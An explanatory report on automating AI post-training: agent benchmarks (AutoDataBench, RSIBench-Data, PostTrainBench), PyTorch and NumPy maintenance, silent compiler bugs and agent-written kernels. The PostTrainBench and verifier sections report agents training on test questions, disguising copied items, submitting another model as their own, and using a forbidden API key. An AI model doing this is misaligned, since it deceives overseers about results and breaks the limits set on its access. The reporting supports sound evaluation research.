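A square can't be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move in that direction at all. The parameters that make a teacher favour owls also slightly affect the numbers it generates, so a student that copies the numbers partly copies those parameters. In a model with different starting parameters, the same numbers depend on the parameters in a different way.

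Developers therefore can't rely on reading or filtering synthetic data to remove a trait. Generating the data with an unrelated model should help, but rejection sampling normally uses an earlier version of the model that will train on the results. The experiments used narrow datasets and deliberately altered teacher models, so the strength of the effect in a large mixed corpus is less clear.

### Writing one new task

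Two benchmarks from September 2026 have the name AutoDataBench. The one by Luo and colleagues measures whether an agent can write a single task that a data team would accept. Each trial, called an episode, works as follows:

1. The target model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempts an existing task six times.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reads the records and lists behaviours that caused failures or could easily have done so. One such behaviour is settling a conflict between two sources by their dates, without checking whether one explicitly replaces the other.
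3. The agent reads the existing task and the six records, but not the list, and writes one new task with a verifier. It has 45 minutes.
4. The target model attempts the new task six times.
5. Claude Opus 5 looks for defects in the new task and decides which of the listed behaviours it tested.

The score is a product:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight defects, such as a verifier that doesn't check the result or a problem copied from elsewhere, and otherwise 1. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the task in one to four of six attempts, and otherwise 0. Quality depends on how many of the listed behaviours the task tests, and reaches 1 at 60 percent of the list, rounded up. If the list has five behaviours, a task that tests three gets 1 and a task that tests two gets 0.67.

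Luo and colleagues used 24 existing tasks in command-line work, scientific computing and office automation. Each agent wrote 48 new tasks, two from each existing one.

| Agent's model | Right difficulty | Usable tasks | Score | Minutes per usable task | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 9 | 0.184 | 244 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 10 | 0.177 | 202 | $27.69 |
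| Qwen3.8 Max | 14.6% | 7 | 0.139 | 283 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 9 | 0.130 | 258 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 5 | 0.097 | 410 | $4.81 |

Getting the difficulty right was the main obstacle. Usable tasks had an average quality of between 0.70 and 0.97, so the agents could generally tell what to test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, writing tasks for itself, got the difficulty right most often but had the lowest score. Seven of its 12 tasks in the right difficulty range failed the gate. An agent can easily keep a task's difficulty by staying close to the original, but it then risks copying it.

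Six attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty. A task that the target model solves half the time would still miss the accepted range one time in eight, because 8 of the 64 equally likely sequences of successes and failures contain zero, five or six successes. Even at the most favourable pass rate, about 0.4, a task would miss 9 percent of the time. Luck can't explain why 75 to 85 percent of the agents' tasks missed. A task that is too hard can also land in the range by luck. If the target model solves it only one time in twenty on average, the chance is 26 percent.

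The agents mostly failed because they didn't test enough. They spent much of their time reading the records, tested a draft on the target model once, made one large change and submitted the result without retesting. Some added a tricky condition and then, for fairness, explained it in the instructions, which made the task easy again.

The models produced some good tasks. One original task was to find an email from a customer and summarise it on Slack, and the target model solved it every time. Kimi K3 turned this into a task for an engineer starting a shift, who must work out from overnight alerts which critical incidents are still open. Later emails close some of them. The target model solved this version in two of six attempts.

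Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes per task. Luo and colleagues also raised its reasoning effort, so they can't say how much of the gain came from the extra time. Each usable task cost $12.62 and took 230 minutes, almost the same as before.

Even the highest cost in the table would pay for only about 20 minutes of a Mercor contractor's time at the average rate of $85 an hour. But that cost excludes the target model's attempts and the judge, and Luo and colleagues did not train a model on any of these tasks to see whether the tasks help.

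The other *AutoDataBench*, by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), does include training. Seven models each revised three kinds of dataset, and in 61 of 63 runs a later version beat the first. In one task, they wrote questions and answers to teach recent facts to a model trained only on text from before 1931. Kimi K3's best datasets raised that model's accuracy from 39 to 61 percent on average, compared with 48 percent for a human-designed set of rules.

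The gains did not always carry over to hidden tests. In a job on document search, all seven models improved the visible score, but on search tasks they had not seen, each did worse on average than a random selection of the training data.

### Revising a dataset after each training run

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn from the results of training. Each agent planned a dataset for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a 35-billion-parameter model, then received the trained model's results and tried again. The training system was fixed, apart from a few settings the agents could choose. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the worked examples, following the agents' plans. Each run was limited to 16 hours and $500 for training and running the model.

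The four agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. They worked on six benchmarks, including three SWE-bench tests, which involve repairing software, and Terminal-Bench, which involves command-line work.

| Benchmark | Before training | Lowest agent result | Highest agent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
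| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |

The chosen model beat the original in 20 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, and did worse in the other four. No agent was best on every benchmark. Each score comes from a single run. As in Curation-Bench, the scores also come from the same problems the agents had used as a guide.

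A later attempt beat the first valid one in 14 of 24 runs (58 percent). In 23 runs, the agent continued after reaching its best score. It ended 18 of those (78 percent) with a lower score and matched its best in the other five.

The 78 percent partly follows from how Meng and colleagues selected the runs, because a search that continues past its best score can't end higher. Agents that learned nothing from feedback might have matched or exceeded the 58 percent. If a run had four attempts whose scores differed only by luck, a later attempt would beat the first 75 percent of the time, and the runs had a median of 4.5 valid attempts.

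Some improvements, though, were much too large to be luck. On AIME, Sonnet 5 made eight valid attempts without scoring above 15 percent, then changed its approach and reached 55 percent. Meng and colleagues found that in strong runs, the agent had correctly identified the model's weaknesses and tested its data rather than relying on its own judgment. For mathematics, it kept solutions whose answers agreed, and for software, it used repairs that had worked when executed.

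The examples also had to teach the behaviour that the test measured. In one case on SWE-bench Verified, training on only the final action of each example gave a score of 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for training on every turn. Strong runs also kept their best model when later revisions failed. These comparisons involve only a few runs, which also differed in other ways, so they suggest causes but do not prove them.

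More thinking may also help. When Meng and colleagues raised Sonnet 5's reasoning effort on SWE-bench Verified, its final score rose from 35 to 52 percent. The model made one fewer attempt but built a larger dataset, and its training costs rose from $182 to $402.

The team also had Kimi K2.6 prepare training data for itself, which is closer to recursive self-improvement. A conversion error had removed the results of the model's commands from the first dataset to produce a score, and the model trained on it solved 8 percent of a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks. A later dataset raised this to 21 percent, but without this training, the model solved 33 percent. The highest score after training, 22 percent, came from a test in which the agent deliberately changed almost nothing. A nearly unchanged model should have scored close to 33 percent, so chance or a problem in the setup may explain part of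 the shortfall.

### Post-training a model from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents control of the training as well as the data. Each agent receives one of four pretrained models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters), one of seven tests to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on an H100 chip. The agent finds or creates data, writes the training code and submits a model.

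In one run, Claude Opus 4.5, working as an agent, prepared a small model for a programming test. The agent's first training job, on 203,000 examples, timed out after almost six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, repaired a missing configuration file and trained the model again. The model's score rose from 0 to 37 percent. Running the agent cost $4.62.

The best agent in the March 2026 paper was Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The table compares that agent's models with the official versions, which the developers post-trained themselves, and with the pretrained models when their prompts included a few worked examples.

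| Test | Pretrained | Pretrained, with examples | Best agent overall | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
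| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the average score, mainly by raising scores on function calling, in which a model must write a correctly formatted command for another program. On the other tests, the models it trained did about as well as, or worse than, pretrained models given examples in the prompt. Much of the gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, as Rank and colleagues also suggest.

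Agents occasionally beat the developers' official versions of models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89 percent on a function-calling test, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. But the agent prepared the model only for that test, while Google had to produce a general assistant.

The agents also used a narrow range of methods. Nearly all the agents trained their models to imitate worked examples, and only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses 1,338 runs and finds that only 900 started any training.

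Many agents cheated. Rank and colleagues had a model inspect each run's code, and in one round of checks it flagged 23 cases among five agents. Some agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into their own code and labelled them "synthetic". Opus 4.6 once changed the names of functions in copied problems. It was the best agent but also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model after its own training had failed.

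GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate data with an OpenAI access key. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in the text available to the model.

Flagged runs received the pretrained model's score, so cheating should not have raised the published averages unless the judge missed it. In July 2026 the benchmark's developers released version 1.1 to prevent cheating. GPT-5.5 scored 27.2 in the official results, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

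Newer agents have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.4 in Gao and colleagues' tests. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) still gives 51.1 for the official models, so the gap is about 15 points, down from 28 in March. The comparison isn't exact, because Gao and colleagues used a less powerful chip but also downloaded useful datasets in advance and gave the agents instructions based on human training expertise.

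Other models can also learn to do this work from agents' records. Gao and colleagues collected records of successful post-training sessions by leading models, removed those that involved cheating or common mistakes, and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remaining 324. Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same tests. The smaller model caught up with some stronger models by imitating them, which is easier than surpassing them.

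### What a verifier can and cannot replace

A verifier can replace people who would otherwise repeat a well-defined check. But someone has to decide what it should check and whether the task is worth learning. The verifier also can't detect failures it wasn't built to check for.

It also normally checks only the result, and agents can reach a correct result in ways that make it worthless. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment in which researchers built "impossible" versions of common tests to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

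Developers can respond by checking how an agent worked as well as what it produced. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires a full record of every successful attempt and gives no credit if the agent found the solution online. An agent's written reasoning often reveals cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a finding that 72 percent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

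People or other models have to read these records, which again requires judgment. In PostTrainBench, a program can correctly confirm that a model's answers match the key even if the model memorised them from the test. Only the training code shows that the model was trained on the test. A model judge read that code, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

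## Who writes and maintains machine-learning frameworks

The agents in PostTrainBench could write a working training script in a few hours because the script only had to give instructions to existing software. That software comes in layers, and different groups write them.

### From model code to the chip

| Layer, from the chip upwards | What it does | Examples | Main developers |
|---|---|---|---|
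| Chip makers' libraries | Carry out common operations quickly on one make of chip | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Nvidia (AMD and Intel have their own) |
| Compilers | Translate a model's operations into code for a chip | torch.compile, Triton, XLA | Meta, OpenAI, Google |
| Frameworks | Define and train models | PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow | Meta, Google |
| Model libraries | Supply ready-made definitions of known models | Transformers | Hugging Face |
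| Training and serving systems | Run a model on many chips or for many users | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, vLLM | Nvidia, Microsoft, UC Berkeley and many companies |

Suppose a model's code contains this line:

`y = relu(x @ W + b)`

A line of a model's code might multiply the input *x* by a table of parameters *W*, add the numbers in *b*, and replace any negative results with zero. Few people who train a model write this line themselves, because a library such as Transformers already contains the code for most published models. If *W* is too large for one chip, a training system such as Megatron-LM splits it among several.

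When the program reaches the line, PyTorch picks a kernel for each of the three operations. On an Nvidia chip, a kernel from Nvidia's cuBLAS library usually does the multiplication, and PyTorch's own kernels do the other two.

When each step runs as a separate kernel, it writes its result to the chip's main memory and the next kernel reads it back. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes up 34 megabytes. The addition and the step that removes negative numbers each read and write the table once, so together they move 134 megabytes. A compiler can merge them into one kernel that moves only 67 megabytes.

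*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages of PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. TorchDynamo reads the Python instructions and collects the operations into a graph. TorchInductor merges and reorders the operations, then writes new code for them, using a language called Triton for graphics chips. Triton's own compiler turns this into machine code. JAX, Google's newer framework, uses a different compiler, XLA, which also produces code for Google's TPU chips.

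People write many of the kernels in the lowest layer by hand, though AI agents now write some. The companies also work together across layers. For example, three Meta employees and one Hugging Face employee wrote PyTorch's *Helion x 🤗 HF Kernels*, about building and distributing fast kernels.

### Who employs the developers

Most of this software is open source, so anyone may read it, copy it and propose changes. Each accepted change is saved as a commit, with a name and date. Osborne, Ye and colleagues used these records in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) to find out who had written three of the projects up to September 2022. They identified the employers of everyone with at least five commits.

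| | PyTorch | TensorFlow | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host company | Meta | Google | Hugging Face |
| Regular developers | 738 | 1,172 | 174 |
| Share employed by the host | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| Host's share of all companies' commits | 84% | 85% | 91% |
| Bus factor | 43 | 78 | 5 |

A project's bus factor is the smallest number of people who together made half of its commits. The name refers to how many developers a bus would have to hit before the project was in trouble. If the two most active developers made 40% and 25% of the commits, for example, the bus factor is 2. Transformers had a bus factor of 5, even though Hugging Face employed only a third of its regular developers.

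Other companies pay their staff to contribute because they need the software to work with their own products. An engineer who had worked on PyTorch for a chip maker told Osborne and colleagues that the team's first goal was to "make sure that PyTorch works well on our GPUs". The team met privately with Meta's team every two weeks to discuss unreleased products. Cloud companies have a similar motive because customers rent their machines to train models.

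Meta also paid Quansight, a consultancy specialising in scientific Python software, to work on the core of PyTorch. Quansight's staff made more commits than any other company's except Meta's. One interviewee guessed that hiring Quansight was cheaper for Meta than using its own engineers. Volunteers made only about 5 percent of PyTorch's commits, though some company employees regarded their contributions as a hobby.

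In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, counted 105,518 commits to PyTorch, more than twice the total in September 2022. In the previous year, 1,352 committers had made 17,009 commits, about 47 a day. The number of people is somewhat lower, because the count treats each email address as a separate committer. Nikita Shulga, one of the leading developers, appears at least three times. The most active committer is a program called PyTorch MergeBot. These figures don't include employers, so they can't show whether Meta's share has changed.

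### How PyTorch is governed

Meta gave PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in September 2022. The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, had 33 member organisations by February 2026, according to PyTorch (2026). It runs conferences and training, and coordinates working groups on subjects such as security and support for different chips. Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia contribute engineers, hardware or expertise to the system that tests proposed changes. The foundation now also hosts vLLM, DeepSpeed and three smaller projects.

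Maintainers, not the foundation, decide which code goes into PyTorch. They have the authority and duty to review, accept and repair changes. Most look after one module, such as the code that spreads training across chips. A few core maintainers have the final say on technical questions and keep their positions if they change employers. In an announcement from before the latest change of leadership, PyTorch listed seven core maintainers, five at Meta and one each at Nvidia and the start-up Fireworks.ai.

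Soumith Chintala, who helped create PyTorch, led this group for years. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) recalls designing the software, managing the product, writing documentation, preparing releases and fixing bugs. He announced his departure in November 2025, but in April 2026 the maintainer list (PyTorch, 2019) still named him as lead and "BDFL", short for "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title among programmers. On May 2, 2026, the core maintainers voted to make Alban Desmaison their lead (PyTorch, *Lead Core Maintainer Change*), and the next version of the list dropped the abbreviation.

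That list, which PyTorch (2026) updated in June, is a better guide to shortages of maintainers than a single bus factor for the whole project. The module for training on many chips has nine active maintainers and eleven former ones. Linear algebra has one active maintainer. Sparse matrices (tables of mostly zeros), Fourier transforms and Windows support have only former maintainers. Desmaison is the only active maintainer of the multiprocessing module and helps maintain three others.

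The core maintainers have authority over the whole project, so they can still repair a module that has no maintainer of its own. But they would first have to understand code that its specialists no longer work on.

### NumPy

NumPy, the standard Python library for tables of numbers, has much less funding. JAX and Transformers require it, and programmers use it for all kinds of data preparation. Ecosyste.ms' *NumPy* counts 516,000 code repositories that depend on the library.

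NumPy has twice saved enough to employ one developer full-time for a year. It hired Sayed Adel from December 2022 and Joren Hammudoglu for 2025. It paid for Hammudoglu's post with donations from people and companies and payments from Tidelift, which channels money from business users to open-source projects. Hammudoglu worked on type annotations, which let tools find mistakes in a program before it runs. Few of NumPy's maintainers know this area well, although many users care about it.

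Most other paid work on NumPy is done by people whose employers let them contribute. In mid-2025, NumPy named eight such contributors: five at Quansight, two at the University of California, Berkeley, and one at Nvidia. Quansight supplies developers to both NumPy and PyTorch.

Grants have helped too. Quansight Labs describes one from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative that included $140,000 for NumPy, about a tenth of what an institute at Berkeley had received for the same purpose. The grant was unusual because applicants could request money for any kind of work. Many funders explicitly exclude maintenance, so a project may find it easier to fund a new feature than repairs to an old one.

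### What maintenance consists of

PyTorch's maintainers handle bug reports and proposed changes for their module, answer users' questions, and keep the documentation up to date. A bug report may describe a real fault, a mistake by the user, or something that happens only on one machine. A maintainer has to reproduce the problem, decide how urgent it is, and find someone who knows that part of the code.

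Nearly a fifth of the 16,557 reports in Ecosyste.ms' records concern "flaky" tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. A developer whose change fails such a test can't tell whether the change is at fault. A program opened 3,127 of the reports, probably including most of those about flaky tests.

A developer proposes a change by submitting a pull request. Automatic tests run on it, and a maintainer reads the code and may ask for corrections. AI agents now write some of these requests, but a maintainer still needs to know how a change might affect code elsewhere in the project. Some mistakes still get through this process. Ecosyste.ms lists 2,403 PyTorch pull requests labeled "Reverted" and 18,337 labeled "Merged", so developers have undone roughly one change for every eight they accepted.

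Maintainers also have to decide how long to keep old code working. Simpson (2026) reports in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* that PyTorch's contributors closed more than 3,000 open issues in one month, reducing the backlog for TorchScript, an earlier way of compiling PyTorch models that the project has since retired. Contributors may therefore have closed many of those issues without fixing anything. vLLM's developers deleted 37,000 lines by removing an old version of its core. They have also begun moving to a stable interface with PyTorch, so that compiled parts of vLLM don't have to be rebuilt for every new PyTorch release.

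New chips create more work. In the third quarter of 2026, PyTorch added initial support for Nvidia's Rubin chips, experimental packages for AMD chips, and updates for Intel chips. In October, *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) announced a PyTorch backend for Amazon's Trainium chips. A backend is the part of a framework that carries out its operations on a particular kind of chip. Somebody has to supply and test code for hundreds of operations, then keep it working as the chip and the framework change.

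PyTorch's developers released three versions that quarter, and vLLM's developers released one every two weeks. Before a PyTorch release, developers make a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and prepare it while work on the main version continues. They created the branch for version 2.16 at the end of November and planned to release that version before the end of the year.

This engineering can make a model much cheaper to run without changing the model itself. According to Simpson, three weeks of work by vLLM's developers after DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out let their software generate 5.3 times as much text with the model in a test on agent tasks.

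### Errors that crash nothing

Some bugs make the software return wrong numbers without a crash to alert developers. Li and colleagues examined 296 PyTorch bug reports that the developers had marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. In 57 of them, or 19 percent, torch.compile had silently changed a model's output. One such bug kept a model in Ai2's OLMo series from learning properly during training.

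Li and colleagues then studied 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. The most common type, about a fifth of the total, involved operations that change numbers in place. Suppose *x* contains the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and *v* is another name for the first two. If a program adds 10 to each number in *v*, *x* becomes 11, 12 and 3, with a sum of 26. If the compiler doesn't account for the link between *v* and *x*, it may add up the old numbers and return 6, with no error because 6 is a valid number.

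When Li and colleagues tried five existing compiler-testing tools on a set of bugs, the tools together caught only 34 percent. The team's own tool uses a language model to alter PyTorch's existing tests so that they resemble the circumstances of past bugs. It found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. Before torch.compile existed, *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) had already documented 77 silent bugs in TensorFlow.

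The same kind of error can reach the public. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three bugs worsened its Claude models' answers for some users in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in XLA, the compiler that translates programs for Google's TPU chips, and was the hardest to understand.

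Claude generates text by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one at random, favoring likelier ones. Before the pick, the software discards the least likely tokens, keeping just enough of the top ones for their probabilities to add up to, say, 0.99. It has to find these top tokens quickly, while the model is spread over dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely tokens.

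The trouble began with rounding, because the model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format but the compiler converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. Suppose, for example, that the most likely token has a probability of 0.4001, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step uses 0.4004 as the cutoff for the top token and another compares the 32-bit value of 0.4001 with it, the most likely token falls below the cutoff and is discarded.

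The bug then developed as follows:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes went missing when the software was set to always choose it. They added a workaround.
2. In late August 2025, they rewrote this part of the code. Believing that they had fixed the cause, they removed the workaround.
3. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in the approximate method itself. For some models and some numbers of simultaneous requests, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

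Anthropic says it relied on benchmarks, spot checks by engineers, and trials with small groups of users before a release. These checks missed the bug partly because Claude often recovers from one bad word, so its benchmark scores barely changed. The same prompt could also fail once and work the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. The code that engineers later wrote to reproduce the bug gave correct answers on an ordinary processor.

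User complaints rose sharply on August 29, before Anthropic understood the problem. The three bugs overlapped, so users reported different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On September 4, Anthropic undid the change for its Haiku 3.5 model. It later realised that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug and undid the change there on September 12. It then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, which turned out to be fast enough, and worked with Google's compiler team on a fix.

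Engineers might have caught the bug earlier with a more direct test, one that runs the exact and approximate methods on the same probabilities and fails whenever they disagree about the top token. The test would have to use the real chips and realistic numbers of requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic tests of single parts of a program. Anthropic responded to the incident mainly by making its quality tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve users.

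Other researchers look for errors while a model is training. A tool called TrainCheck records what stays constant in runs known to be good and warns when a new run breaks the pattern. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, according to *torchtest2* (2026). The tool requires a comparable good run, which developers of a new kind of model may not have.

### Dependence on a few people and firms

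A company that controls a project can change the terms on which others use it. Hugging Face once replaced the open licence of its text-generation-inference software with a more restrictive one without consulting contributors. A developer at a start-up told Osborne and colleagues that his company then stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects. It and several others continued with a fork, an independent copy of the last open version. Open licences allow forks, but a fork of PyTorch would also need engineers who understand the compiler and the chips, and many of those engineers work for the companies that already control PyTorch's development.

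Outside developers are also at a disadvantage because they can't see plans companies discuss in private. The companies compete with each other for influence too. The former chip-maker engineer recalled asking Meta to confine AMD's changes to AMD's own part of the code when AMD's bugs slowed the team down.

Moving a project to a foundation doesn't necessarily end one firm's dominance. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research which found that IBM continued to dominate Eclipse, a set of programming tools, long after it set up an independent foundation for the project.

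There is still a good case for corporate funding. Few volunteers could test a change on six makes of chip or would want to investigate flaky tests in their spare time. Rival chip makers all need PyTorch to run well on their products, so several companies would have a reason to keep paying for it if Meta lost interest. The change of lead maintainer also went smoothly. Chintala kept the position for months after announcing that he was leaving Meta, his colleagues elected a successor, and the project put out three releases in the following quarter. NumPy depends less on any single company, but it has had to save up to pay for each year of a full-time maintainer's work.

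PyTorch seems unlikely to collapse suddenly. A more realistic danger seems to be the gradual neglect of parts that no company needs. The June maintainer list is consistent with this. AMD's chips have two active maintainers and Intel's mathematics library has three, while sparse matrices and Fourier transforms, which matter less to companies selling chips for language models, have none.

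## Automating kernels and training code

Kernel writing suits automation better than any other part of framework development. PyTorch already contains a trusted version of most operations, so a program can check a new kernel's output against it and measure the kernel's speed. An agent can run these tests and try again without asking anyone. By contrast, no quick test can settle whether PyTorch should keep supporting an old feature.

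There is also a lot of this work, because each kind of chip needs its own kernels. Meta runs its models on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips. *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one kind of chip.

### One operation, step by step

Suppose an agent has to speed up an operation that multiplies two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and then replaces negative results with zero, a step called ReLU. PyTorch may use a separate kernel for each step. The search for a faster version repeats this loop:

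1. The model proposes a kernel. For example, the kernel might divide the result into 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, and apply ReLU to each tile before writing it to the chip's main memory.
2. A compiler translates the kernel into machine code. If this fails, the model receives the error message.
3. A test program runs the new kernel and the PyTorch version on the same inputs and compares the results.
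4. If the results match, another program times the kernel over many runs. A profiler, which records what the chip is doing, shows whether the kernel spends most of its time on arithmetic or on waiting for memory.
5. The search keeps the kernel if it is one of the fastest so far and otherwise discards it. The model reads the measurements and proposes another version.

The test in step 3 can't demand identical results, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order changes the rounding. It accepts a new value *y* in place of the reference value *r* if

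|*y* − *r*| ≤ *a* + *b*|*r*|

For one kernel, Liao and colleagues set *a* to 0.0001 and *b* to 0.0005, so if the reference value is 2, the new value can be off by up to 0.0011. In their system, a kernel's score is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's running time, or zero if the kernel fails the test.

The chip limits how much the agent can gain. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, so the multiplication takes at least 137 microseconds. A separate ReLU kernel reads and writes a total of 67 megabytes, which takes another 20 microseconds at 3.3 trillion bytes a second. If both kernels already ran at these limits, merging them would make the operation about 15 percent faster. A tenfold gain would be possible only if the existing kernels were very slow.

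PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a search on an H100 for a kernel that multiplies a very wide table by a single column of numbers. The first working kernel took 9.52 milliseconds. The profiler showed that each copy of the program used too many registers, the chip's fastest storage, so few copies could run at once. Using fewer registers cut the time to 6.80 milliseconds, and two further changes to how the kernel read memory cut it to 4.03. The agent then gave every row of the table its own copy of the program, cutting the time to 1.95 milliseconds.

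That is almost five times as fast as the first version, but only 7 percent faster than PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, which took 2.09 milliseconds. When the same language model worked without profiler data, trying one idea after another, its best time was 3.20 milliseconds. It kept refining its original design and never tried the one-row version.

Some proposals make a kernel slower. In one round, the agent enlarged the tiles to reduce waiting for memory, but the running time rose by 37 percent. The agent recorded the likely cause and a list of similar changes to avoid, and this record was available in later rounds.

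### Gains in company systems

Companies have used such searches on language models and on recommendation models, which choose the ads and posts people see. The table combines results from Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), PyTorch, and Nvidia's *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

| System | What became faster | Kind of model | Chip | Compared with | Reported gain |
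|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelEvolve | Serving the Andromeda model | Ad recommendation | Nvidia | torch.compile and chip makers' libraries | Over 60% more requests handled |
| KernelEvolve | Training an ads model | Ad recommendation | MTIA | Previous version | Over 25% more data processed |
| AlphaEvolve | One matrix multiplication kernel | Language (Gemini) | TPU | Experts' settings | 23% |
| AlphaEvolve | Training Gemini | Language | TPU | Previous version | 1% less time |
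| CAKE | One attention kernel for a Kimi model | Language | Nvidia | Official kernel | 2.05 times as fast |
| KernelAgent | 100 single operations | None in particular | H100 | Default torch.compile | 1.56 times as fast on average |

The first four rows describe systems in regular use. Meta's large percentages are for ads models, while the only figure for training a large language model is Google's 1 percent. Liao and colleagues also made individual operations in the language model Llama 3.1 8B run 3.3 to 4.6 times as fast as the PyTorch versions, but the whole model did not necessarily speed up by that much.

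KernelEvolve uses Claude, GPT-5 or Meta's own models to write versions of a kernel, and searches through up to hundreds of them. Liao and colleagues first tested whether it could write correct kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on the H100, AMD's MI350 and Meta's MTIA v3, and all 480 passed. Most of these operations are simple, such as addition or cosine. Correct kernels weren't always faster than PyTorch's, and the one for addition ran at 0.70 times PyTorch's speed.

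Even an adequate kernel can be valuable on a new chip. On an older version of MTIA, PyTorch lacked some operations needed to prepare data for ads models, so an ordinary processor had to do them. For one model, adding a separate group of servers for this preparation increased the time within which 99 percent of requests finished from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Because MTIA is proprietary, language models' training data contains no public code for it, so Meta's engineers wrote a library of manuals and advice for the agent to search. According to Meta, the system cuts weeks of expert work on a kernel to hours, but someone still has to prepare these documents for each new chip.

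AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and has Gemini models alter the promising ones. For the matrix multiplication kernel, it changed only how the work was divided into tiles, not the mathematics. The 23 percent speedup reduced training time by only 1 percent because the kernel accounts for little of the total. If its share is *f*, making it 1.23 times as fast saves *f*(1 − 1/1.23) of the total, so a 1 percent saving implies that *f* is about 5 percent.

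A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPU chips. In two days, the system had also found better rules for managing a cache, a job that had taken people months. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) adds that Klarna's search tried about 6,000 programs over three weeks. InfoQ also notes that the published gains were reported by Google and its customers and have not been independently tested.

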